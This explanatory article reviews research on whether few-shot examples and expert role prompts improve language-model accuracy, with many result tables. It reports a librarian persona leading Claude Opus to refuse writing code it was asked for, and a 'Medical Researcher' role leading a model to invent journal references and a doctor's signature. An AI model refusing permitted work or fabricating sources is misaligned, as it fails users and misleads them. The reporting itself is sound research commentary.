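*Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on arithmetic in which addition comes before multiplication, so 3 + 2 × 4 is 20. The prompt stated the rule, and each worked solution listed the steps.

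The researchers compared ten randomly chosen solutions with ten solutions to problems the model had got wrong. The selection program gives the model one problem after another. When the model gets one wrong, the program adds that problem and its correct steps to the prompt before continuing. The most successful version collected mistakes on easy expressions only. The table shows accuracy for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek's reasoning model, on 200 expressions per row.

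| Expressions | Gemini: none | Gemini: random | Gemini: easy mistakes | DeepSeek: none | DeepSeek: random | DeepSeek: easy mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level of brackets | 94.7% | 97.5% | 97.2% | 95.5% | 80.5% | 96.0% |
| Two levels, short | 74.3% | 80.5% | 87.0% | 67.5% | 66.5% | 87.0% |
| Two levels, medium | 56.5% | 71.0% | 78.5% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 68.0% |
| Two levels, long | 46.5% | 67.5% | 76.5% | 36.0% | 48.5% | 61.0% |
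| Three levels, short | 44.5% | 45.0% | 58.5% | 31.5% | 35.5% | 47.0% |

Solutions based on easy mistakes helped both reasoning models at every level, by up to 30 points, so DeepSeek's general advice against few-shot prompts does not hold for every task. However, ten random solutions lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy on the easiest expressions from 95.5% to 80.5%. The researchers ran each DeepSeek test only once because of the cost, but a 15-point drop on 200 expressions is far larger than chance would usually produce.

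Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not a reasoning model, gained even more on the easiest expressions. Its accuracy rose from 63.5% without examples to 90.5% with ten random solutions and 96.7% with solutions based on its mistakes.

Layout also affected accuracy. The results for Gemini come from prompts that put each step on its own line. When the prompts listed the steps in brackets instead, examples had little effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's accuracy or lowered it. For all the models, accuracy levelled off at around ten solutions and in most cases declined beyond 50.

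Both studies used unfamiliar rules and stated them in the prompt, so unfamiliarity alone does not determine whether examples help. The models' accuracy without examples is a better guide. Without examples, most models already answered almost all the football questions correctly, as the DeepSeek model did with the easiest expressions, so adding examples could mainly introduce errors. On the harder arithmetic, the models often failed to apply the rule, and the examples gave them correct steps to copy.

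### When examples are still worth adding

Examples are most likely to help when a model makes many errors without them and the examples show how to avoid those errors. A sensible first step is therefore to run the prompt without examples and read the outputs that the scorer marked wrong.

If the answers are right but in the wrong form, a more exact description of the format or a more tolerant parser may be enough. If that doesn't work, one to four examples usually fix the problem. If the model misapplies a rule, solved versions of the cases it got wrong are a better choice than random examples. If it already gets nearly everything right, examples are more likely to raise costs than to improve accuracy.

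Tasks with many categories can justify longer prompts, because a handful of examples can't cover 77 kinds of message. Even then, it makes sense to try one similar example per category before thousands of random ones. Small and older models also benefit from extra examples more often, although for Llama 3.1 8B the benefit reversed abruptly.

None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. The findings on reasoning models come from systems released in 2025, so they are a reason to try a zero-shot prompt first on a current model, but they are not enough to predict how well it will work.

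The shop could compare prompts with no examples, four examples and eight on its 200 labelled messages, using several different sets of examples. If its examples are as short as the bank's, four would add about 100 tokens to each request. Over a thousand messages, that comes to 100,000 tokens, compared with 128 million for 5,390 examples. If the four-example prompt performs as well as the eight-example one, the shop has no reason to add more examples. It should then check the chosen prompt on labelled messages that it kept out of the comparison.

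## Whether an expert role makes answers more correct

Unlike worked examples, a role instruction usually adds no information about the task, but it could still help by steering the model towards better parts of what it learned in training. Mathematicians presumably make fewer mistakes in algebra than most people who write about it online, so "You are a mathematician" might make correct algebra a more likely continuation. The clearest tests are questions with a checkable answer, such as exam questions and maths problems.

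### The first evidence for roles

In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 invent a suitable expert for each of 52,000 instructions and then answer in that role. For "Describe the structure of an atom", it wrote a paragraph about a physicist who specialises in atomic structure. They gave it three worked examples of such descriptions to follow.

GPT-4 then compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones, rating the expert version better 48.5% of the time and the ordinary version better 23% of the time. These ratings don't measure correctness, and length may have affected them, since the expert answers were 28% longer on average. A fixed sentence telling GPT-3.5 to answer as an expert in the field did not change the length.

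*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) applied the same method to reasoning benchmarks, where an answer is either right or wrong. The average gain was 1% and not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured correctness in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, testing the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on twelve sets of reasoning problems. Their prompt was a short conversation in which the user assigned a role, such as an excellent maths teacher, and then asked the question after a ready-made reply accepting the role. The table shows accuracy on six of the twelve sets.

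| Task | No role | "Let's think step by step" | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 53.5% | 53.9% | 63.8% |
| Simple arithmetic problems (SVAMP) | 75.3% | 76.3% | 83.8% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 76.0% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 23.8% | 53.2% | 84.2% |
| Tracking a flipped coin | 55.2% | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 38.7% | 73.5% | 67.7% |

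The role beat the plain prompt on ten of the twelve tasks and came within 0.3 points of it on the other two. The three largest gains came on the last three tasks in the table, where GPT-3.5 Turbo gave little or no reasoning without a role but wrote out its steps with one. Asking it to think step by step also made it write out its steps, and scored higher than the role on two of the three. Reasoning models write out their steps anyway, so they should gain much less from such a role.

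Some of the roles also contained instructions. For the swapped objects, the model was given the role of a recorder who "will fully record the whole process". This is an instruction to write down every step, which might have worked just as well without the role.

The gain on AQuA needs another explanation, because the model already reasoned through those problems without the role. The full role prompt added 26 correct answers out of 254 questions. The sentence "you are a math teacher" added nine on its own. The other 17 came from praising the teacher, casting the user as a student and including a reply that accepts the role, with six of them coming from the cheerful invitation to explore mathematics at the end of that reply.

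The teacher's expertise also made little difference. In the same conversation format, a mathematician scored 60.2% on AQuA, while a police officer and a farmer each scored 59.8%, one question fewer. On SVAMP, the mathematician and the police officer tied. Roles that suggest incompetence did lower accuracy, and a "math rookie" scored 45.3% on AQuA.

### 162 roles and no gain

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as mother or friend, as roles on 2,410 multiple-choice MMLU questions covering 26 subjects. It worded each role in four ways, including "You are a lawyer" and "You are talking to a lawyer". A later revision of the study covers nine open models from the FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, the newest from 2024.

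None of the 162 roles gave significantly better accuracy than using no role. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. More roles lowered accuracy in Llama 3 70B than in smaller models, while no role had a significant effect on Qwen2.5 7B or 72B.

Matching the role to the subject helped very little. Prompts with a role from the question's field, such as a lawyer for a legal question, scored 0.4 percentage points higher than prompts with a role from another field, or one extra correct answer in 250 questions. This figure does not compare a matching role with no role.

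One role may not suit every question, so Zheng and colleagues also looked for the best role for each question. Accuracy rose significantly when they picked it after seeing which roles had led to the right answer. But this would happen even if roles worked like random rewordings. If each role had only a 2% chance of producing the right answer to a hard question, and the chances were independent, at least one of 162 roles would succeed 96% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁶²).

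A role that improves answers is useful only if someone can pick it in advance. One method chose the role most similar to the question. Another used a trained classifier to identify the question's subject, with 78% accuracy, and then chose the role that had worked best for that subject. Most methods for picking a role did only slightly better than choosing one at random, and for Qwen2.5 72B they did worse.

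Choosing between finished answers may work better than choosing a role beforehand. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who improved reasoning accuracy by selecting between an answer generated with a role and one generated without. But selecting between two answers can help even when neither uses a role, so a fair control would select between two answers generated without one.

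### Separating a role from a rewording

Adding a role also changes the wording of the prompt, and rewording alone can change answers. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, separated the two effects by using "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it as a control, since differences among these 30 prompts should come from wording alone. They compared the control prompts with 162 other roles, a different set from the one Zheng and colleagues used, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and five open models.

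Accuracy varied more across the 162 roles than across the 30 paraphrases for every model and dataset, partly because there were more roles. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the gap between best and worst is about 30% wider for 162 prompts than for 30. But the number of prompts can't explain the whole difference, because the paraphrases mostly scored close to the prompt with no role, while the gap between the best and worst roles reached 38.6 points for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

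Roles therefore have an effect of their own. This does not show that expert roles help, because the test included many roles that nobody would choose for accuracy. The worst-performing role was a person with a fascist ideology. GPT-4 was the least affected model, with a gap of 4.6 points between its best and worst roles.

Luz de Araujo and Roth also ranked the prompts by their accuracy on MMLU, averaged over the seven models. A rank of 1 is best.

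| Subject | No role | Matching experts, average | Best matching expert | Matching experts on all of MMLU, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 4 | 1 | 75 |
| Computer science | 22 | 22.7 | 5 | 60.3 |
| Psychology | 3 | 1 | 1 | 56 |
| Health | 1 | 58.6 | 4 | 90.6 |

Expert roles ranked much higher in their own subject than on MMLU as a whole, where the prompt with no role ranked first. Even in their own subject, expert roles on average outranked the no-role prompt only in psychology, which had just one matching role. The best expert role outranked it in three subjects, but a user would have to test all the candidate roles to find the best one. Ranks also don't show the size of the differences, which may be only a fraction of a point.

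### Three tests for a role

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used roles to improve results. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, and some had no comparison without a role. It then proposed three tests of what a role should do.

The first test compares an expert role with no role:

expertise advantage = accuracy with the expert role − accuracy with no role

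An expert role should never make answers less correct, but it need not improve them, since a good model should do its best without being told that it is an expert.

The second test uses details that have nothing to do with the task, such as a name:

robustness = lowest value of (accuracy with an irrelevant role − accuracy with no role)

Ideally this is zero. The third test checks whether relevant details have the expected effect, for instance whether a graduate does better than someone with only primary schooling. It uses Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the roles in pairs:

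fidelity = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

Suppose a model scores 70% as an expert in history, 74% as an expert in ancient history and 72% as an expert in Minoan civilisation. If accuracy should rise with specialisation, two of the three pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so fidelity is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Fidelity ranges from −1, when every pair is reversed, to 1, when every pair is in the expected order.

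The tests covered nine open models: Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 72 billion. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions on facts, reasoning and maths. Each model always generated the most probable next token.

Some expert roles, such as "You are an expert in biology", were the same for a whole task. For others, Gemma 2 27B read each question and named a broad, a focused and a niche expert for it. The role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert.

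This standard is easy to meet, because a role with no effect always meets it. It is even easier to meet on tasks with few questions. The smallest task had 200 logic puzzles, and if a role changed whether the answer was right on 10% of them, a 4-point drop in accuracy would still not be statistically significant.

Llama 3.1 70B did best. Focused expert roles significantly raised its accuracy in 37% of tasks, and expert roles written for individual questions never significantly lowered it. Gemma 2 27B did significantly worse with niche expert roles in 22% of tasks and better in only 11%.

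Some of these roles also gave the model hints. One task asks models to answer from a passage that contradicts the real facts, such as a text that names the wrong singer of a song. A sample role for this task describes an expert in applying information from a passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". This works as a more specific instruction because it specifies which source to trust. Expert roles helped or did no harm on this task in all nine models, but in physics and engineering they did harm or failed to help.

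The fidelity results were weaker. In most tasks, matching, related and unrelated experts performed about equally well. Averaged over models and tasks, each step up in education added 0.7 points, each step in specialisation added 0.8, and each step towards the right field added 0.2. An unrelated expert is two steps from a matching one, which makes a difference of 0.4 points, the same small difference Zheng and colleagues found.

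The largest Llama and Gemma models performed better in more educated roles, as expected, in 51% to 88% of tasks. But a model can produce this pattern by answering badly as an uneducated person, so the pattern doesn't mean that an expert role raises accuracy.

### What an irrelevant detail can cost

For the robustness test, the prompts gave the model one of twelve names, such as Gustavo or Yumi, or one of six favourite colours. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 points.

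That figure is the most extreme result from 18 irrelevant details, 27 tasks and nine models, or 4,374 comparisons. A typical name lowers accuracy far less. Even the score for a single task is the lowest across all the names or all the colours. If names and colours had no real effect and measured accuracy varied randomly around the no-role score with a standard deviation of 1 point, the worst of twelve names would still fall about 1.6 points below that score on average, and the worst of six colours about 1.3 points.

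The same problem affects statistical significance. A single comparison at the 5% level has a 2.5% chance of showing a false loss. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false loss would be 26% with twelve names and 14% with six colours. Significant effects appeared in 14% of tasks for Qwen2.5 3B with colours, which chance could explain. They appeared in 59% of tasks both for Llama 3.1 70B with colours and for Llama 3.1 8B with names, which is more than chance could explain.

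Irrelevant details lowered accuracy on average as well as in the worst case, and larger models were no more robust. Some of the biggest drops might come from rigid scoring, because the researchers extracted answers with fixed text patterns.

In 3% to 14% of tasks, depending on the model, even the worst irrelevant role did significantly better than no role. A detail such as a favourite colour is no help with algebra, so almost any added sentence seems to have improved results on those tasks. When an expert role does better than no role, the expertise may therefore not be the reason.

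Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three ways to make models ignore irrelevant details:

- Tell the model to use its role's expertise and not let irrelevant attributes affect the answer.
- Have the model answer without a role, then revise the answer in the role.
- Do both.

Overall, these methods made expert roles less useful across the nine models and did not improve robustness. Only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B became more robust without losing the benefit of expert roles. The two methods that involve revision also tended to lower fidelity, probably because the first answer limited how much the second changed. Leaving out a name or colour that serves no purpose is simpler and doesn't require a second answer.

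### Why the findings conflict

The largest gains reported recently come from Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined a role with an instruction to think step by step and tested 20 non-reasoning models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4.1, on seven benchmarks. Accuracy rose by up to 44 points, and the role prompts beat both prompts without a role in about two thirds of cases.

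But for each model and benchmark, the results include only the best combination of role and position in the prompt. Most of the open models were tested with two predefined roles in three positions, so the best of six role prompts was compared with the better of two ordinary ones. If all eight were equally good, a role prompt would come first 75% of the time, so role prompts coming first two thirds of the time is no evidence that roles help.

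The 44-point gain also looks like the result of scoring errors. Gemma 3 12B scored 23% on AQuA with step-by-step reasoning and 67% with a role added. AQuA has five options, so guessing would score about 20%, yet the same model solved 85% of the GSM8K problems without a role. The scorer took the first text that looked like an answer, which could easily be a letter or number from the reasoning. Gemma 2 9B scored 4% on AQuA when given the role of a poet, far below guessing, which suggests that the scorer often misread the output.

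Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, used better controls and a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Kassis tested the model on 4,488 questions from nine science benchmarks, each with five system prompts. One prompt was a detailed profile of a matching profession, typically about 2,500 words long, with advice on methods, tools and common mistakes. The table compares its accuracy with that of the other four.

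| Other system prompt | Accuracy of the matching profile, relative to it |
|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | −0.6 points |
| The profile's opening sentence, which states the role | −0.5 points |
| A general guide to scientific rigour | −0.9 points |
| A profile of an unrelated profession | −0.3 points |

The 95% interval for the first difference runs from −1.5 to +0.2 points, so any average benefit of the full profile is likely to be very small. The first two rows imply that the one-sentence role and "You are a helpful assistant" differed by only about 0.1 points. Kassis works for the company that makes the profiles, which stood to benefit from a gain. The profiles made each answer 2.2 to 4.5 times as expensive.

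A less careful test could have found a large benefit. On one benchmark, 28% of requests with the short assistant prompt initially failed because of provider errors, compared with about 1% of those with a profile. Counting failed requests as wrong answers would have put the profile 17.6 points ahead. Long prompts with no relevant expertise had equally few failures, so expertise did not explain the lower failure rate. After Kassis repeated the failed requests, the lead shrank to 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

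Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they tested and measured. Xu and colleagues measured a judge's preference, and Kong and colleagues used elaborate prompts with a model that often didn't reason unless prompted to. Zheng and colleagues mostly tested knowledge, which a role cannot supply. The 2025 tests found more gains partly because they included reasoning tasks and used a new expert role for each question, sometimes with a hint about how to answer it.

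An expert role can also make answers less accurate. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports losses on MMLU. For a question with a checkable answer, the default should be no role, unless a test on similar questions shows a gain. The appliance shop would do better to state its refund rule in the prompt than to assign the role of "experienced customer service manager" and hope the model guesses the rule.

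## How the effect of a role depends on the task

A role can help or harm more on open-ended tasks than on exam questions, because open-ended answers can be good or bad in more ways. A label for the kettle message is either right or wrong, but even a role that adds no facts could change the vocabulary, length, caution and layout of a reply to the customer, and how much the reply assumes the customer already knows.

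### What a role can change without adding facts

Programming tasks let researchers measure style and correctness separately. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve such tasks, five times each, with no role or with a biography of one of three invented people. Maya is a thorough engineer, Ron is a minimalist engineer and Linnea is a research librarian.

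| Role | Opus 4.8: length of answer | Opus 4.8: tests passed | GPT-5.5: length of answer | GPT-5.5: tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,472 characters | 92.2% | 1,569 characters | 96.8% |
| Maya | +16% | 86.9% | −3% | 95.7% |
| Ron | −30% | 89.7% | −25% | 96.0% |
| Linnea | −20% | 67.1% | −9% | 94.5% |

No role made the code more correct, although both models passed so many tests without one that they had little room to improve. Ron's biography mentions that he usually writes shorter code than his teammates, so the models may have followed that hint.

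Linnea's biography doesn't mention code, yet in 55 of 60 answers Opus said that it was a librarian or otherwise not a programmer. In 12 of the 60 it wrote no code. Those 12 scored zero and the other 48 averaged about 84%, so the missing code accounts for roughly two thirds of the loss. GPT-5.5 never made such a disclaimer or left out the code. Salomon and colleagues decided to count the disclaimers only after noticing them, so the finding needs to be repeated in a study that plans the count in advance. It is still a clear example of a role producing behaviour in only one of two models that the role's writer never asked for.

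A role can also change whether a model attempts a task. In an example from *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, a model without a role refused to write a detailed case study of a named patient. When given the role of "Medical Researcher", it wrote one, and later in the conversation it added invented journal references and a doctor's signature.

### What happens inside the model

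As a model processes text, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Researchers can compare these with and without a role. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) uses a method from Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, by Chen and colleagues. The model answers under a prompt that encourages a trait, such as "Respond like a strategic planner", and under one that discourages it, such as "Do not plan or outline". Then

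persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Steering means adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes, which strengthens the trait without changing the prompt.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in *The Assistant Axis*, using up to 1,200 answers per role. The roles varied mainly along a range from fantastical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. Without a role, the models' activations were almost at the professional end of this range. The models therefore already behave much like a consultant by default, which may help explain why expert roles rarely make answers more correct.

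A role does more than push activations in one direction. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) identified a direction for empathy in models' activations. A cynical role lowered a measure of empathy by up to 0.74 points but barely moved the activations along that direction. In Llama and Mistral models, steering along the direction changed the measure and the activations together.

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) traced how changing a single word in a role, such as "good student" to "bad student", affects the answer to an exam question. They copied activations from one run into the other to see which parts of the model mattered. Early layers turned the word into a richer representation, which middle attention layers then used. The effect on answers was tiny. In Llama 3.2 1B, negative descriptions lowered the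 probability of the correct answer by about 0.3 percentage points compared with positive ones.

In *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested whether Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters reason differently when given different medical roles. The roles changed activations mostly in the early and middle layers, and the differences faded in the deepest ones. Switching off the neurons that responded most to one role, such as resident, reduced performance about as much for another, such as medical student, which suggests that the roles don't rely on different parts of the model.

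The medical roles did not reliably improve accuracy, including in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5 72B scored 72.3% on one medical exam in the role of a medical student and 70.7% in the role of an expert doctor. Liang and colleagues conclude that roles mainly change style. Their evidence supports this for multiple-choice questions and medical roles, but essays or more varied roles might produce larger differences.

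### Depth and clarity

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, measured several qualities of open-ended answers separately. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology under four conditions:

- no role
- a one-sentence role, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist"
- a detailed role that a similarity search picked from 38 experts
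- a detailed role that Gemini Flash picked from the search's shortlist

Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which condition had produced them.

| Quality | No role | One-sentence role | Role picked by search | Role picked by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.896 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.514 | 4.550 |
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 3.986 | 4.005 |
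| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.780 | 4.809 |
| Relevance | 4.749 | 4.728 | 4.725 | 4.780 |
| Overall average | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.349 | 4.382 |

The overall average, which also includes a score for time-sensitive facts, barely changed because gains in depth largely offset losses in clarity. A specialist and a beginner might therefore prefer different prompts even though the prompts' average scores are almost equal.

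The detailed roles were designed to encourage professional terminology, so the model lost some clarity by following the prompt. But the one-sentence role had a similar, smaller effect, raising depth by 0.185 and lowering clarity by 0.180. Only the detailed roles raised the safety score, which suggests that the extra caution came from their descriptions and not from the job title.

The effect also depended on whether the user asked an advisory or a conceptual question. Advisory questions were requests for guidance, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs, and conceptual questions were requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation.

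| Type of question | Number | No role | Role picked by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 850 | 4.376 | 4.403 |
| Conceptual | 284 | 4.435 | 4.319 |

The loss on conceptual questions was about four times the gain on advisory ones. With these figures, the role would help overall if fewer than about 19% of the questions were conceptual. In this test 25% were, so the overall result partly reflects the mix of questions.

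Prompts with a role chosen by Gemini also scored higher than prompts without one in medicine (4.457 against 4.394) and psychology (4.445 against 4.389), but prompts without a role scored highest in the other four fields. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people asking about medicine and psychology more often want careful advice. The type of question may therefore matter more than the subject.

### Longer answers and the judge's preferences

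The detailed roles also made answers substantially longer. Longer answers have more room for depth, and model judges often score them higher even when they are no better. Xiao and colleagues did not report how much longer the answers were or compare answers of equal length. They also did not test a prompt that asked for a longer, more technical answer without assigning a role. Such a prompt might have produced the same trade-off.

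A preference for long answers could inflate the depth scores but would not explain why clarity fell. Length itself may have reduced clarity. In *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), which tested replies to hate speech, role instructions tended to make replies longer, and longer replies were harder to read.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* controls better for answer length. It took requests in which real users had assigned a role, removed the role from one copy, and gave both versions to eight models. A model judge used a checklist to score each answer's depth from 1 to 5. In four Qwen3.5 models, the role raised depth by 0.97 points on average. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the gain was 0.46, so about half of the improvement was associated with longer answers.

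The size of the gain also depended on which model judged the answers. On the same 200 pairs of answers from the largest Qwen3.5 model, the gain was 0.37 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, 0.28 with GPT-5.4 and only 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. All three judges' scores showed a gain, but a user who rated answers as Claude did would hardly notice it.

Each request also contained one to three exact constraints, such as a required number of sentences or a forbidden word, and a program checked whether the output met them. The table shows the results for five of the eight models.

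| Model | Depth, no role | Depth, role | Met all constraints, no role | Met all constraints, role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 | 3.83 | 78% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 75% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 | 3.80 | 89% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.99 | 2.04 | 89% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3.24 | 4.20 | 85% | 56% |

All eight models broke constraints more often with a role, and their success rates fell by 17 to 30 points. The scoring did not use a judge, and adjusting for length hardly changed the estimate. In one example, the user asked for a search pattern to find German salary terms and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. As an "analyst", it kept commas out of the pattern but added an introduction and explanatory notes that contained four.

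### Recall and instruction following

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (the PRISM study) offers a general explanation of when roles help. It tested six models with 12 roles, each in versions of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens. The shortest maths role was "You are a mathematician."

MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest roles and 66.3% with the longest. These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that a model judge rates from 1 to 10, scores were higher with a role in five of eight categories.

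| Rose with a role | Fell with a role |
|---|---|
| Extraction (+0.65) | Coding (−0.65) |
| Science and technology (+0.60) | Humanities (−0.20) |
| Reasoning (+0.40) | Maths (−0.10) |
| Writing | |
| Roleplay | |

A "safety monitor" role also raised refusals of harmful requests. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the longest version of the role raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% (from 42 to 56 of the 79 prompts).

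The researchers attribute these results to the stage of training at which a model acquires each ability. Factual recall comes mainly from pretraining, while tone, format and refusals come mainly from instruction tuning. The researchers suggest that a role strengthens the model's tendency to follow instructions, which helps with tone, format and refusals but interferes with recall. If so, a longer role should increase both effects, as it did on MMLU and the safety tests. The effects should also be larger in models with more training on system prompts. This fits the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost more accuracy on MMLU and gained more refusals than Qwen2.5 7B or Mistral 7B.

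### How well the explanation holds up

The evidence that roles damage recall is questionable because the study used log-likelihood scoring, which can create large false differences between prompts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.3% on social science questions without a role and 21.8% with one, which is worse than guessing.

For social science, the study used the role of a "genuinely helpful assistant", not a social scientist. It used the same role for a group of miscellaneous subjects, where Llama's accuracy fell only from 74.2% to 68.0%, while its accuracy on social science fell below chance. Interference with recall does not easily explain why the same role would affect the two groups so differently.

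The full results for Qwen2.5 7B support this. In science (68.3%) and humanities (63.6%), the model was exactly as accurate with a matching expert role as with no role. All of its loss came from the two groups given the helpful assistant role. When Liang and colleagues let the same model write its answers to medical questions, some of them from MMLU, doctor roles made almost no difference. Much of the apparent damage to recall therefore probably comes from the scoring.

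Prompt length cannot explain most of the MMLU loss, because roles of about five tokens lowered the score by 3.6 points, compared with 5.3 points for the longest roles. In the programming experiment, the librarian's biography was about as long as the engineers', but only hers made Opus decline to write code.

Distraction is harder to rule out as an explanation, since irrelevant details such as a name can also lower accuracy. The PRISM study mostly compared roles with other roles and did not test unrelated text of the same length. Liang and colleagues did test unrelated sentences, such as "This is a sentence." These affected accuracy on medical tasks about as little as the roles did, but much longer unrelated text might have had more effect.

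The gains on MT-Bench are also uncertain, because each category has only ten questions and most of the reported margins of error are between 0.2 and 0.6 points, about as large as many of the changes. Llama 3.1 8B's scores moved in the same direction as Qwen2.5 7B's in seven of the eight categories, which supports the account. But Mistral 7B got worse in all eight, including writing and roleplay, and its average fell from 8.74 to 7.16.

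The abilities also appear to have been grouped after the results were known. The study lists reasoning without examples among the abilities from pretraining, and roles should damage those abilities. The reasoning score rose instead, which the study attributes to better-structured answers.

Judges may have rewarded that structure more than the content. The researchers write that the science role added no knowledge but made the format closer to what the judge expected. They also found direct evidence of such a bias while developing their method. When Mistral 7B graded its own maths answers one at a time, it preferred the version with a role 68% of the time. Yet Mistral's maths score from a separate judge, Qwen3 32B, fell from 9.05 to 6.10 when Mistral used the role.

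The simplest explanation for the safety role's effect is that the role contained instructions. Its longest version included an instruction to keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content". All three safety tests used harmful requests, so they did not measure whether the role also made the model refuse harmless ones.

Five of the six models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the sixth was Mixtral 8x7B. Roles may affect small models more. In *Persona Matters* (2026), steering towards personality traits changed the quality of Qwen3 4B's answers by 0.172 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed Qwen3 32B's by only 0.021. Size is not the only factor, though, because steering towards an "evil" trait lowered the quality of gpt-oss-20b's answers by 0.443.

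Results from newer models also conflict with the claim that roles improve instruction following. All eight models in the study with exact constraints, including GPT-5.4, followed the constraints less well when given a role. "Format" may mean different things in the two studies. A judge can reward an answer for looking professional, while a program checks whether it contains exactly eight sentences. A role seems to help more with making an answer look professional and can make a model worse at meeting exact constraints.

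There is therefore better evidence that roles bring out styles and habits the model already has than that they also block its access to facts, which remains doubtful.

### When any role will do

Two of the six models were reasoning-distilled, meaning their developers had trained them on the output of a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Almost any role raised their MT-Bench scores in the same three categories. The table averages the two models, and its middle column also averages all 12 roles, most of which did not match the task.

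| Category | No role | Average of all roles | Matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 5.55 | 6.26 | 6.53 |
| Coding | 5.40 | 6.23 | 6.43 |
| Science and technology | 6.07 | 6.46 | 6.30 |

Most of the gain therefore did not come from the expertise in the role. The researchers note that reasoning, code and science dominated the distillation data, and suggest that any long, structured context triggers the habits the models learned from that data. If so, a block of unrelated instructions might have worked just as well. The benefit was also narrow, since the average over all eight categories rose for the Llama-based model but fell slightly for the Qwen-based one. Both models are small, so the finding may not apply to current reasoning models.

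### Using a role only where it helps

Since roles help on some requests and hurt on others, the researchers trained models to decide when to use what a role offers. PRISM stands for Persona Routing via Intent-based Self-Modeling. It works as follows:

1. The model writes questions that suit each of the 12 roles.
2. It answers each question with and without the role.
3. It compares the two answers twice, in opposite orders. The role wins only if the model prefers its answer both times.
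4. Training teaches a small set of added weights to reproduce the winning answers without the role in the prompt.
5. A small classifier, called a gate, learns to predict from the question whether to switch those weights on.

With Qwen2.5 7B, the gate switched on the added weights for about 6% of MMLU questions and 73 to 78% of harmful requests. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at 71.7%, and the average MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 7.23 to 7.76 on MT-Bench, also without losing accuracy on MMLU. For the two reasoning-distilled models, the gate used the original weights for at least 97% of requests, so the method changed little.

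These results show that using a role selectively can work better than using it everywhere. They do not confirm the explanation based on recall, because a gate that learns from cases where the role helped or hurt would work whatever the reason for the effect.

A prompt writer can apply the same idea without training anything. For each kind of request, they can compare answers with and without a role, swapping the order of the answers to reduce the judge's bias. The appliance shop could test a role this way for its advice to customers. It should also test a direct description of what it wants, such as a short, polite reply in everyday language. The model would then not have to infer from a job title how much depth and clarity to aim for.

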